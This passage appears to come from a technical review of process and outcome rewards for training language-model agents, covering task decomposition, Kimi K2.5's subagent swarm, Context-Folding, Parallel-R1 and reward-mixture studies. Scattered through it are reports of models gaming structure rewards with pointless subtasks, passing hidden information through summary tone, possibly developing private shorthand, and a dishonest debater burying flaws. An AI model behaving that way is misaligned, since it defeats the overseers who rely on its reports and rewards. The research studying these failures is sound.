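The most common practical objection to decomposition is that many problems have no natural boundaries. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the model write subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then ask them again and fail again. Answering subquestions in separate contexts scored about 4 points lower than a chain of thought on each of the two question sets best suited to splitting, and 5.3 and 3.4 points lower on the other two. Surprisingly, losing context seems to hurt performance even when the boundaries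 are fairly natural.

Putting the context back does not reliably help. Reppert and colleagues rewrote each paragraph of a paper so that it made sense by itself. Adding this step to an otherwise identical method raised accuracy from 55% to 65% for listing experiments, but lowered it from 78% to 75% for trial groups and from 61% to 54% for how well participants followed the treatment.

Combining the results can also fail. Reppert and colleagues cite research in which models gave the wrong final answer to about 40% of the questions for which they had answered every subquestion correctly. Errors in the subtasks cause further failures. If a task needs ten independent subtasks and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

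Breaking a problem down can make it harder to check. Shah and Farquhar describe this in debate, where two models argue and a judge decides between them. A dishonest model can split an easy problem into many hard ones, so that its opponent can't tell which one contains the flaw. The risk is smaller when people design the split, but one reader of Ought's post doubted that large modular systems are easier to understand, because a person might predict the behaviour of a model trained for one clear outcome better than that of a program with thousands of lines.

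When part of a task won't split, a designer can leave it as one large step and accept that nobody supervises what happens inside it. This is reasonable when most of the task has natural handovers, as a literature review or a loan decision does. It helps much less with a hard proof. One idea in a proof can change what all the other steps should be, so the large step would contain nearly all of the reasoning.

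## Task breakdowns learned under outcome rewards

If nobody knows where a task should be split, a designer can let the model choose the splits and train it on the grade for the final result. Most such systems add a small reward for how the model organises the work, such as for starting a subtask or keeping to it. Like step scores, this reward is added to the outcome reward, but it doesn't depend on whether any step is correct.

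### Why models stop delegating

To delegate well, a model has to find separable parts of the task, write instructions for each part that make sense on their own, and combine the results. A model new to this will do some of these steps badly, so its early attempts to delegate often score no better than working alone.

Suppose a model solves a task 50% of the time when it works alone and 40% of the time when it delegates, and it delegates in one attempt out of eight. Its delegated attempts get negative advantages on average, so training makes delegation rarer, even if practice could have raised the success rate of delegation to 80%. Once the model delegates in only 1% of attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no delegated attempt to learn from.

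*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls this serial collapse. *Parallel-R1* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured something similar in a 4-billion-parameter model that can open several lines of reasoning side by side and then summarise them. The model did this in 95.6% of its solutions after supervised training, but one version did so in only 13.6% after reinforcement learning on accuracy alone. That version's average accuracy rose from 31.7% to 47.1% over the same period, so much of the parallel reasoning it gave up may have been useless.

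### Kimi K2.5's parallel agents

Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its Agent Swarm mode, a main agent called the orchestrator can create subagents, write their instructions and run many of them at once. Each subagent works in its own context (the text it can read) and sends back one message. The orchestrator's reward is

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

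The first term rewards starting subagents, the second rewards the rate at which they finish their subtasks, and the third rewards the quality of the final result. The weights on the first two terms shrink to zero over the course of training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

Gradually reducing the weights to zero has a smoother effect with Kimi Team's algorithm than it would with GRPO. Both subtract the group's mean reward, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, that division cancels the weights, so GRPO would keep rewarding subagents at full strength until the weights reached exactly zero.

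Training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are frozen checkpoints, small models at first and larger ones later, and the trainer treats their messages like any other outside input. Kimi Team froze them because the correctness of the final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. Freezing them also prevents them from learning to pass hidden information to the orchestrator, as the model in the MONA loan experiment did through the tone of its summaries. The orchestrator still gets credit at every stage for the final result, which MONA would not allow.

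The training tasks include searches across many independent sources, large batches of downloads and analysis of long documents. A single agent would struggle to finish them within its step limit, so splitting the work has an advantage. The prompts don't tell the model to do this, but accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
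| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, single agent may clear its context | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The first row exaggerates the benefit because the single agent failed automatically whenever it ran out of context. When it could discard its history and carry on, the gap shrank from 17.8 points to 3.5. The in-house benchmark also favours a swarm, since it includes tasks such as reading more than 100 documents. WideSearch is better evidence. On that benchmark, the swarm scored 6.3 points higher, averaged over four runs, and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

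The swarm could also use far more total computation than the single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100. These comparisons also can't separate the effect of the structure rewards from the effect of having subagents, because they only compare a trained swarm with a single agent.

### Pointless subtasks and what counters them

A model rewarded for starting subagents can earn that reward by creating many that do nothing useful. Kimi Team calls this spurious parallelism. For example, an orchestrator asked to reduce 16/64 could start ten subagents that each restate the problem, much as Solution D did by itself.

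The finishing term is supposed to counter this. It discourages subtasks that are impossible or that the subagent abandons, but the easiest way to raise the finishing rate is to assign easier subtasks. For example, a subagent told to restate a problem will finish every time.

A second safeguard is a limit on critical steps, which count the time that the work takes when subagents run in parallel:

$$\sum_{t} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

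The step count for each stage $t$ is the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, plus those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 20, 30 and 50 steps, the stage counts as 51 steps. Splitting the longest job into two of 25 steps reduces the count to 31. Adding ten trivial subagents leaves it unchanged, so the limit favours a balanced split but doesn't penalise pointless subtasks, as long as another subagent takes longer. Fading the weights removes the reward for these subtasks, but by then the model may create them habitually, with little penalty for doing so.

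An orchestrator can earn the outcome reward by ignoring its subagents and doing the work itself. The main protection against this is choosing tasks that are too long for one agent.

### Context-Folding's penalties for poor branching

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, penalise bad task splitting instead of rewarding more splitting. A single model works on the main thread and can open a branch for a subtask, work there and return a message. The software then removes the branch's steps from the model's context and keeps only the message. Branches run one at a time and can't open branches of their own.

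With the outcome reward alone, the model tended to fill the main thread with long searches, or to stay in a branch after finishing its subtask and start the next job there. Sun and colleagues therefore give each token a penalty $Q$:

- −1 for tokens in the main thread once it fills more than half the context limit, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for every token of a branch that strayed outside its subtask, according to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model
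- −1 for tokens in a turn with a failed tool call.

With $R_i$ as the outcome reward of attempt $i$, the advantage of its token $t$ is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{\mathrm{clip}(R_i + Q_{i,t},\, 0,\, 1) - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where the clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. If an attempt fails, $R_i$ is already 0 and no penalty can lower it further. The penalties therefore affect only successful attempts, like a gate on right answers, and the judge has no influence on groups in which every attempt fails.

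The penalty for straying is also mild. If half the group succeeds, a stray branch in a successful attempt gets +0.6 instead of +1, so training still reinforces it. The branch becomes less likely only when more than 80% of the group succeeds. An overfull main thread gets −1, the same as a failed attempt.

The judge decides from the branch's instructions and the returned message. A model could satisfy it by writing instructions so broad that nothing falls outside them, or by omitting out-of-scope work from the message. Broad instructions would probably lead to a few large branches, but the number of branches per task rose from 3.5 to 5.0 on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents.

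Sun and colleagues trained the same 36-billion-parameter model in several ways and also tested it on repairing software (SWE-bench Verified):

| Agent | Context limit (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, GRPO | 32,000 | 44.6 | 48.0 |
| One thread, GRPO | 327,000 | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Summarises when full, GRPO | 32,000 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Branches, before training | 32,000 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
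| Branches, GRPO | 32,000 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Branches, GRPO with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

The outcome reward alone made the branching agent much more accurate, so it didn't fail completely. The penalties added 5.3 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 1.6 on SWE-bench, which is eight tasks in each case. (The paper's text gives the first gain as 7.7 points, but its own table supports only 5.3.)

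The effect on behaviour was larger. On SWE-bench, the share of tasks that the agent completed within its context limit fell from 78% to 61% with outcome-only training and rose to 96% with the penalties. On BrowseComp-Plus, the penalties cut the main thread from about 22,000 tokens to 8,000. The penalties target these habits directly, so some of this effect is expected.

A version that ran its branches in parallel read more web pages (110 versus 80) but scored 61.3%, about the same as the sequential version. Splitting the task seems to help here mainly by keeping the context short.

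*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) criticises this kind of training for treating a summary as an ordinary action. A summary also changes what the agent reads from then on, so the inputs to its later steps keep shifting as the model learns to write different summaries. Their method computes separate losses for summaries and for other actions.

### A part-time bonus for parallel thinking

Zheng and colleagues rewarded parallel thinking in only two of every ten training steps. In those two, a correct answer received a reward of 1.2 if the solution contained a parallel block and 1.0 if it didn't, while a wrong answer received −1 either way. The other eight steps rewarded accuracy alone.

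A model can't collect this bonus without solving the problem, but it can add a block that contributes nothing. GRPO makes the temptation strongest on easy problems, because in a group of right answers its normalisation scales the difference of 0.2 up to full strength. This probably helps explain why such an occasional bonus had such a large effect on how often the model used the blocks:

| Training reward | Solutions with a parallel block | Average on four maths benchmarks |
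|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model never taught parallel blocks | 0% | 45.1 |
| Accuracy only | 13.6% | 47.1 |
| Parallel thinking | 80.3% | 43.5 |
| Alternating | 63.0% | 46.8 |

Alternating the rewards preserved the parallel blocks with almost no loss of accuracy, but it didn't improve the average. The best model, which averaged 48.9, trained first on easy problems, with a positive reward only for right answers that included a parallel block, and then on harder problems with a reward for accuracy alone. It ended up using blocks in 27.3% of its solutions. The 8.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is relative, and amounts to 3.8 points over the first row of the table.

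As training progressed, the blocks moved towards the end of the solution. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a change from exploring possible solutions to checking an answer the model already has. But while a bonus is available, putting a block after the answer is also the safest way to earn the bonus, so the block's position alone doesn't show that the model is really checking its answer.

They also tried the alternating rewards for 200 steps, then rewarded accuracy alone. The model used the blocks less, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 kept improving and peaked at 25.6%. The paper describes this as 42.9% above its baseline, which implies a baseline of about 17.9% and a gain of two or three problems out of 30. A temporary structure reward may therefore help a model explore even if it later drops the structure, although this result comes from one small model at its best checkpoint.

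### AgentFlow's single grade for every turn

A designer can avoid structure rewards by making the model delegate. *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentFlow, a system built around a fixed loop. In each turn, a planner chooses a subgoal and a tool, an executor runs the tool, and a verifier checks whether the system has enough information to stop. A generator then writes the answer from a shared memory of the turns. All four parts use the same 7-billion-parameter model, but training updates only the planner. The planner can't skip the loop, but it can still avoid searching or running code, because one of its tools just prompts the untrained model for an answer.

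The reward is 1 if a language model judges the final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Every planner turn in an attempt gets the same advantage, including wasted turns. As in ordinary outcome-only training, the method can distinguish good turns from bad ones only by averaging over many attempts.

| System | Search | GAIA (assistant tasks) | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best other 7-billion-parameter system | 42.4 | 19.1 | 37.0 | 59.4 |
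| AgentFlow, untrained planner | 47.2 | 17.2 | 31.7 | 56.5 |
| AgentFlow, trained planner | 57.3 | 33.1 | 51.5 | 63.5 |

Before training, AgentFlow trailed the best competitor in three of the four areas, which fits the idea that splitting a task helps little until the model learns to split it well. Most of those competitors were trained with other recipes, so comparing the trained and untrained planners is more reliable.

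The untrained planner averaged 38.5% on six benchmarks. Replacing it with GPT-4o, a much larger model, raised the average by 5.8 points. Training the original planner to imitate GPT-4o's plans lowered its average by 19.0 points, while training it on outcomes raised it by 17.2. Outcome rewards can therefore teach a model to choose good subgoals, at least when the model cannot stop choosing subgoals altogether.

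### Rewards for the shape of the reasoning

*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) applies structure rewards to the reasoning trace itself. The model writes its reasoning as a graph in which each step is a node with a label, such as "generate" or "reflect", and a list of the earlier nodes it builds on. One model writes the whole graph and can read all of it, so there is no delegation.

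A program computes five scores from the links and labels, without judging whether the content is correct, and takes their weighted average:

- how well the nodes follow format rules, for instance that a step combining results has at least two parents
- one divided by the number of disconnected pieces
- the share of tokens on a path from the problem to the answer
- whether any such path exists
- the share of nodes that lead to the answer.

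Let $g$ be this average for a solution, $\bar g$ its mean over the solutions in the group with the same mark (right or wrong), and $p$ the share of right answers in the group. The advantage is

$$A = \begin{cases} 1 - p + \max(0,\ g - \bar g) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -p + \min(0,\ g - \bar g) & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Good structure can raise an answer's advantage only when the answer is right, and bad structure can lower it only when the answer is wrong.

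For the four solutions to 16/64, suppose that the five scores have equal weight, the problem and each step are nodes of equal length, and all nodes follow the format rules. A, B and C are unbroken chains, so each has $g = 1$. D's seven restatements are dead ends that branch off from the problem, which lowers its $g$ to 0.75. The advantages are +0.5 for A and C, −0.5 for B and −0.63 for D. The method detects D's padding without a PRM, but it can't distinguish C from A because an invalid step can link to its neighbours just as a valid one does. The model also writes the links itself, so a last node presented as combining D's answer with all seven restatements would return D's $g$ to 1.

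Liu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ordinary text | 76.5 | 67.8 | 31.5 |
| Supervised, graphs | 81.6 | 75.0 | 40.0 |
| GRPO | 88.8 | 79.9 | 43.8 |
| Full method | 91.2 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| Full method without the last two scores | 83.1 | 76.6 | 35.8 |
| Full method with GRPO's usual advantage | 84.2 | 76.2 | 32.5 |

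The full method beat GRPO by two to three points. In the last row, where the graph rewards went into an ordinary GRPO advantage, accuracy on AIME fell below the 40.0% the model had reached before reinforcement learning. A structure reward can evidently do a lot of harm if it competes with the outcome reward.

The clearest benefit was shorter reasoning. Adding the scores for disconnected pieces and for tokens on the path to the answer cut the average length of solutions to AIME problems from 22,500 tokens to 7,040 and raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

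### What subtask records reveal

A record of subtasks could make a system easier to oversee than one long trace, because a reader can check the parts separately. In a demonstration of Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator assigned 32 subagents to 24 hours of video from a game, one for each file, and had them save their findings separately. Someone who doubts one timestamp can open the analysis of that video and ignore the other 31. (The orchestrator's trace cites an instruction to use subagents for large videos, so it didn't think of this split by itself.)

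As with breakdowns designed by people, the record is more informative if later steps can't get the same information any other way. The five systems differ a good deal in this respect:

| System | What later steps can read of a subtask | Does training change how the model writes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | a message and any saved files | no, the subagents are frozen |
| Context-Folding | a message and any changed files | yes |
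| AgentFlow | an entry in the shared memory | only the planner's part |
| Parallel-R1 | everything | yes |
| Graph Reasoning Paradigm | everything | yes |

Kimi K2.5 looks best on both counts, although its orchestrator could still learn to write misleading instructions. In Context-Folding, the same model writes and reads the messages and is trained on outcomes to do both without a KL penalty, so it could develop a private shorthand. The links in a reasoning graph offer the least assurance, because the model can use any earlier text, even without declaring a link to it.

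In one version of Parallel-R1, the model cannot use one parallel line of reasoning while writing another. With accuracy as the only reward on hard problems, this version scored 47.1, and the version without that restriction scored 48.9. Separating the lines may have lowered the score, but the two versions also differed in their earlier training.

The main experiments in these papers measure accuracy, speed, length and how much the models use the structure. Li and colleagues call AgentFlow's memory transparent, and Liu and colleagues call their graphs more interpretable, but higher accuracy is not evidence for either claim.

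Sun and colleagues come closest to a test by measuring how often branches keep to their assigned subtasks. On SWE-bench, the rate fell from 47% to 42% with outcome-only training, which fits Ought's concern that end-to-end training makes the parts of a system lose their meaning. With the penalties, it rose to 75%. That makes a branch's instructions a better guide to what happened inside it, but one branch in four still strayed. If the measure relies on the same evidence as the penalty, it would also miss stray work that the branch leaves out of its returned message.

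Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested separate contexts more directly and found that answers depended more on the written reasoning, but they prompted their model rather than training it. One could repeat their test on a trained orchestrator by altering a subagent's message and checking whether the final answer changes. One could also test whether the subtask records help a monitor by planting hints in the tasks, as Guan and colleagues did, and comparing a monitor that reads those records with one that reads a single agent's trace.

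## Direct comparisons of the combinations

Most results so far come from papers that propose one scheme and test it against outcome-only training. A few studies instead train the same model separately on an outcome signal, a process signal and a mixture of the two, which makes it easier to tell what each contributes.

### The first comparison, in 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. For outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those with the right answer, and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, it learned to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model for wrong steps.

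The team also trained two kinds of reward model. One learned from final answers to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end correctly. The other, a PRM, learned from about 10,000 human step labels. At test time the system generated 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model's help.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
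|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then outcome | vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Outcome only | answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Answer-trained reward model | same model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then answer-trained reward model | same model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then PRM | same PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same accuracy but very different rates of flawed reasoning. In one flawed solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right number of face masks for two days. Adding outcome training to imitation slightly improved accuracy. Flawed reasoning also rose slightly, but the increase was within the noise.

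The reward model trained only on answers did about as well as the process reward model (PRM). It agreed with the human labels on 85% of steps, but on only 77% with the answer-based labels used to train it. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer and check it. Outcome labels can therefore produce something close to a process signal when they are used to train a reward model, which then scores the policy's outputs.

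They warned that this might be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In other settings, bad behaviour can improve the outcome, such as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting more satisfaction.

The rates of flawed reasoning are also uncertain because the raters often disagreed. For the first row, the rate is 7.9% if both raters must find a mistake and 31.7% if one is enough. For imitation, the corresponding rates are 4.8% and 18.0%.

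Sound reasoning also made it more useful to let the system decline questions. When it could decline the 30% of questions on which its reward model was least confident, the error rate fell by a factor of five for the imitation-trained model and three for the outcome-trained model. The team tentatively suggests that a reward model can estimate its own confidence better when the steps are usually correct.

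### Synthetic problems with checkable steps

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) generated arithmetic word problems for which a program can give every correct step, because human raters are slow and inconsistent. They trained a model with 100 million parameters from scratch on problems that take 2 to 10 operations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested it on problems with 15 to 20.

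A step counts as correct if it works out a quantity from the reference solution, uses the right earlier quantities and gets the right value. The process score $r_{\text{proc}}$ is the share of reference steps that the solution gets right, so extra steps can't raise it. The reward is

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{out}} + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{proc}}$$

A stricter version pays the outcome reward only if every step is correct.

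Including the process score raised first-attempt accuracy on the hardest problems by 4–5%. The mixture of 20% outcome and 80% process gave the best balance, and the strict version improved results further. But a solution counted as correct only if all its steps and its answer were right. The process reward therefore trains part of what the test measures, and we can't tell from the gain how many more final answers were correct.

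*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a similar reward to train a 107-million-parameter model on synthetic logic problems. A right answer earns 0.2, plus 0.8 if the whole reasoning trace matches the reference, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

Suppose that Solution A's three steps are the reference solution for 16/64. The GRPO advantages would be:

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
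|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% outcome, 80% process | +1.50 | +0.26 | −0.62 | −1.14 |
| Outcome, only if every step is right | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 0.2 for the answer, 0.8 more for a matching trace | +1.70 | −0.73 | −0.24 | −0.73 |

The ordinary gate on right answers still reinforced C, but all three rewards make it less likely, partly because the process score here counts four times as much as the answer. A weight that high is safe only with a very reliable checker. The first reward also reinforces B, a wrong answer, because two of its three steps match.

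Outside synthetic data, matching against one reference solution can reject correct steps. A model that reduced 16/64 by halving both numbers four times would be right, but most of its steps would fail the match. This probably matters little in the generated problems, where every solution needs much the same quantities.

Checking every step also doesn't guarantee that training generalises. Zhu and colleagues used the same reward in 15 runs with different training data. When problems asked for a missing event in a story, training often made the model worse at the kinds it hadn't been trained on. The drop was statistically significant in six of the ten runs they tested for it.

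### Five reward mixtures on grade-school maths

GSM8K's reference solutions include intermediate calculations, so a program can compare a model's steps with them. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a reference calculation, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They kept the GRPO settings fixed and varied only the weight on the process reward.

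| Process weight | Outcome weight | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no written reasoning | – | 33.13% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |

Process-only training beat outcome-only training by 10 points, which is surprising because the comparison measured final answers. One reason may be that the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so the process reward already includes most of the outcome signal. The process reward also provides information about every intermediate result, which the outcome reward leaves out. The two runs therefore differed in how much information the model received, as well as in the type of reward.

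The run with a process weight of 0.1 did worse than outcome-only training. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted. GRPO's normalisation could contribute, since it cancels the low weight when all five attempts at a problem are wrong but not when some are right. But that wouldn't explain why higher weights did well. Each figure also comes from a single training run, so chance is a serious alternative explanation.

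Accuracy and sound reasoning did not go together. On 45 of the test questions, they also assessed the reasoning:

| Training | Logically valid traces | Difference in length from the reference (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 3.00 |
| Outcome only | 40% | 3.64 |
| Process only | 22% | 6.49 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 60% | 3.49 |

According to the abstract, process-only traces are more valid and closer to the reference length than outcome-only ones, but the results table shows the opposite on both counts. Process-only training produced long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves, even though many of their calculations were right. A small outcome weight seems to have prevented most of this while lowering accuracy by 2.6 points. With 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 60% is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but another training run might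 give a different result.

### Repeating the comparison with more seeds

In one experiment, Singh and colleagues added a progress reward, estimated from sampled continuations, to the outcome advantage of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All runs had the same number of updates, so the comparison didn't account for the extra compute used to sample the continuations. With the progress reward weighted at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, accuracy over 14 random seeds was equivalent to that of outcome-only training to within 3 points. At a weight of 5, it was 12.4 points lower.

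Three points is a wide margin, since outcome-only training gained only 5.6. The result rules out a large benefit at low weights but not a modest one. With different training settings, the same reward did lead by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. In a 43-run sweep on a 7-billion-parameter model, however, no step-based reward beat the average outcome-only gain.

An accurate process signal can evidently still do damage if it is weighted too heavily. At the high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the part of each update that came from crediting steps differently stayed almost perfectly aligned with an independent estimate of what would improve accuracy. Meanwhile, the model's choices became much more random, and its KL divergence from its starting point reached about 30 times that of the low-weight runs.

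### Agents that search for documents

Longer tasks should favour process signals, because an outcome reward then spreads one grade over more decisions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter agent that writes search queries, extracts evidence and answers questions. Their process-trained system, ReasonRAG, scores a partial attempt by sampling $k$ continuations:

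$$Q_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, \alpha^{n_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is how well the final answer of continuation $i$ matches the correct one, $n_i$ is its total number of steps, and $\alpha$ is at most 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a correct answer would score 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five, so adding unnecessary steps lowers the score.

GPT-4o generated the attempts, using a tree search to explore different next steps. The agent then learned from about 13,000 pairs of next steps to prefer the higher-scoring step in each. Both steps in a pair start from the same point, so the higher score effectively marks the one that makes more progress.

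| Training | Exact answers, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitation of the preferred steps | 23.9% |
| Outcome reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Process preferences, 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

With 5,000 questions, process training led outcome training by 13.2 points, but the outcome-trained agent did slightly worse than the untrained one. Doubling the outcome-trained agent's questions cut the gap to 2.5 points. That is a better estimate of the difference, because outcome training seems to have barely started working at 5,000 questions.

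Even in that comparison, the agents differed in more than the kind of reward. The process-trained agent learned from GPT-4o's attempts through preference training on a fixed dataset, while the outcome-trained agent learned from its own attempts through online reinforcement learning. Access to GPT-4o's steps is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since imitating the preferred ones gained only 1.9 points. The paper also finds process training more efficient in GPU hours, but hours on the team's own four GPUs can't include the compute used for GPT-4o's tree search.

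The study has no conventional mixed condition, but its step scores come from final answers. Its "process-only" signal is therefore outcome information that the trainer has spread over the steps.

### A process reward that fades out

The video-editing study *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* compares ways of combining process and outcome signals. It trains Qwen3.5-9B to make film trailers through four kinds of task: choosing shots, putting them in order, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. After outcome-only training, the last kind, called Fine Cut, takes more than 60 turns on average, compared with 30 to 40 for the others.

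Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, scored each turn, and the trainer normalised these scores among attempts at the same task and turn number. It then added them to the outcome advantage with a weight $\lambda$:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

The trainer normalised the two parts separately, so GRPO didn't cancel the weight $\lambda$, and lowering it weakened the process signal. One run kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates and then lowered it to zero over the next ten, much as Kimi K2.5's training phased out its rewards for delegation.

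| Training | Average of the three shorter tasks | Fine Cut | All tasks | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Decaying process weight | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the agent learned to keep gathering evidence. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 after outcome-only training, and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. With the decaying weight, the agent inspected nearly as many frames but usually finished.

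Almost all of the benefit came from Fine Cut, where the decaying weight improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training. On the shorter tasks the two schemes were about equal. In a judge's ratings of the untrained model's turns, attempts at Fine Cut mixed good and bad turns much more than attempts at the other tasks did. Giving every turn the same credit would therefore have been less accurate on Fine Cut, which may explain the difference, though the study didn't test this directly.

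Several limitations call for caution. The team chose when to lower the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. The main comparison includes only one fixed weight, and a smaller one might have worked as well. Fine Cut has 26 test tasks from six films, and each scheme's results come from one final checkpoint. The only judge on Fine Cut is a model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. A different model scored the turns, but the two may share preferences that the process reward trained the agent to satisfy.

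Making the signal even denser didn't help. The team also trained the agent to match, token by token, a frozen copy of itself that was given extra information. When the copy was given the reference answer, the overall score was 0.277, about the same as without training. When it was given a suggestion from Gemini for each turn, the score fell to 0.044.

### The gains side by side

The next table gives one figure for each of several schemes. Gains are in percentage points over outcome-only training unless marked otherwise. The benchmarks and baselines differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the schemes.

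| Scheme | Parameters | Domain | Gain over outcome only | Reasoning quality measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added step scores, with Clip and Delta | 1.5 billion | maths | +0.9 | no |
| Lowest step score added | 7 billion | maths | +3.8 | no |
| PRIME | 7 billion | maths, code | +4.1 | no |
| Matching steps, weight 0.9 (Palandye and colleagues) | 0.5 billion | maths | +7.4 | yes, on 45 questions |
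| Matching steps, weight 0.8 (*Interplay* study) | 0.1 billion | synthetic arithmetic | 4–5% | yes, by a program |
| Turn scores, decaying weight | 9 billion | video editing | +3.4 | no |
| Progress of a prover model | 2 and 9 billion | maths | over +7 | no |
| Progress from sampling, equal training time (Singh and colleagues) | 1.5 billion | maths | −7.8 | no |
| PROF | 7 billion | maths | +1.8 | yes, by a model |
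| HERO | 4 billion | maths | +3.7 | no |
| Verifiable process supervision | 8 billion | chess | +0.2 | yes, by rules and models |
| Language reward | 7 billion | maths, code | none, or slightly negative | language consistency only |
| KL penalty | 32 billion | code with loopholes | no comparable figure | yes, by a model |
| Imitation, then outcome (Uesato and colleagues) | 70 billion | maths | +3.3 | yes, by people |
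| Cold start, corrected software | 7 billion | maths | +11.5 | no |
| Penalties for poor branching | 36 billion | web search | +5.3 | only whether branches kept to their subtasks |

Most of the results are positive, but most also come from the people who designed the scheme, and failed schemes are less likely to get their own paper. The clearest negative result is from Singh and colleagues, who fixed their hypotheses and main comparisons in writing before each study. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models found that PRMs are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions or guiding a search. The survey found a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes did better.

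### How far the evidence goes

Gains of one to four points are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Singh and colleagues used 54 pairs of runs to establish a gain of 1.7 points, and 60 pairs to establish a gain of 0.8 points, for a different technique that picks training problems the model is expected to solve about half the time. Most of the comparisons in the table use one run or a few runs per condition.

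Tuning can also produce differences of this size. On one small model, Singh and colleagues gained 1.9 points by doubling the learning rate of outcome-only GRPO, which matched the gain from their problem-selection method. On another model, the same change lowered the score by about three points. A team that tunes its new scheme carefully but runs the baseline with default settings could therefore find a gain that doesn't come from the process signal. Software errors can have even larger effects. Fixing two bugs raised the cold-start baseline for LUFFY by almost nine points.

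Compute is a further problem, because a process signal nearly always requires more of it. Comparing methods after equal numbers of updates leaves out this extra compute. In Singh and colleagues' main comparison, the sampled progress reward was ahead after equal numbers of updates but well behind once they included the extra compute.

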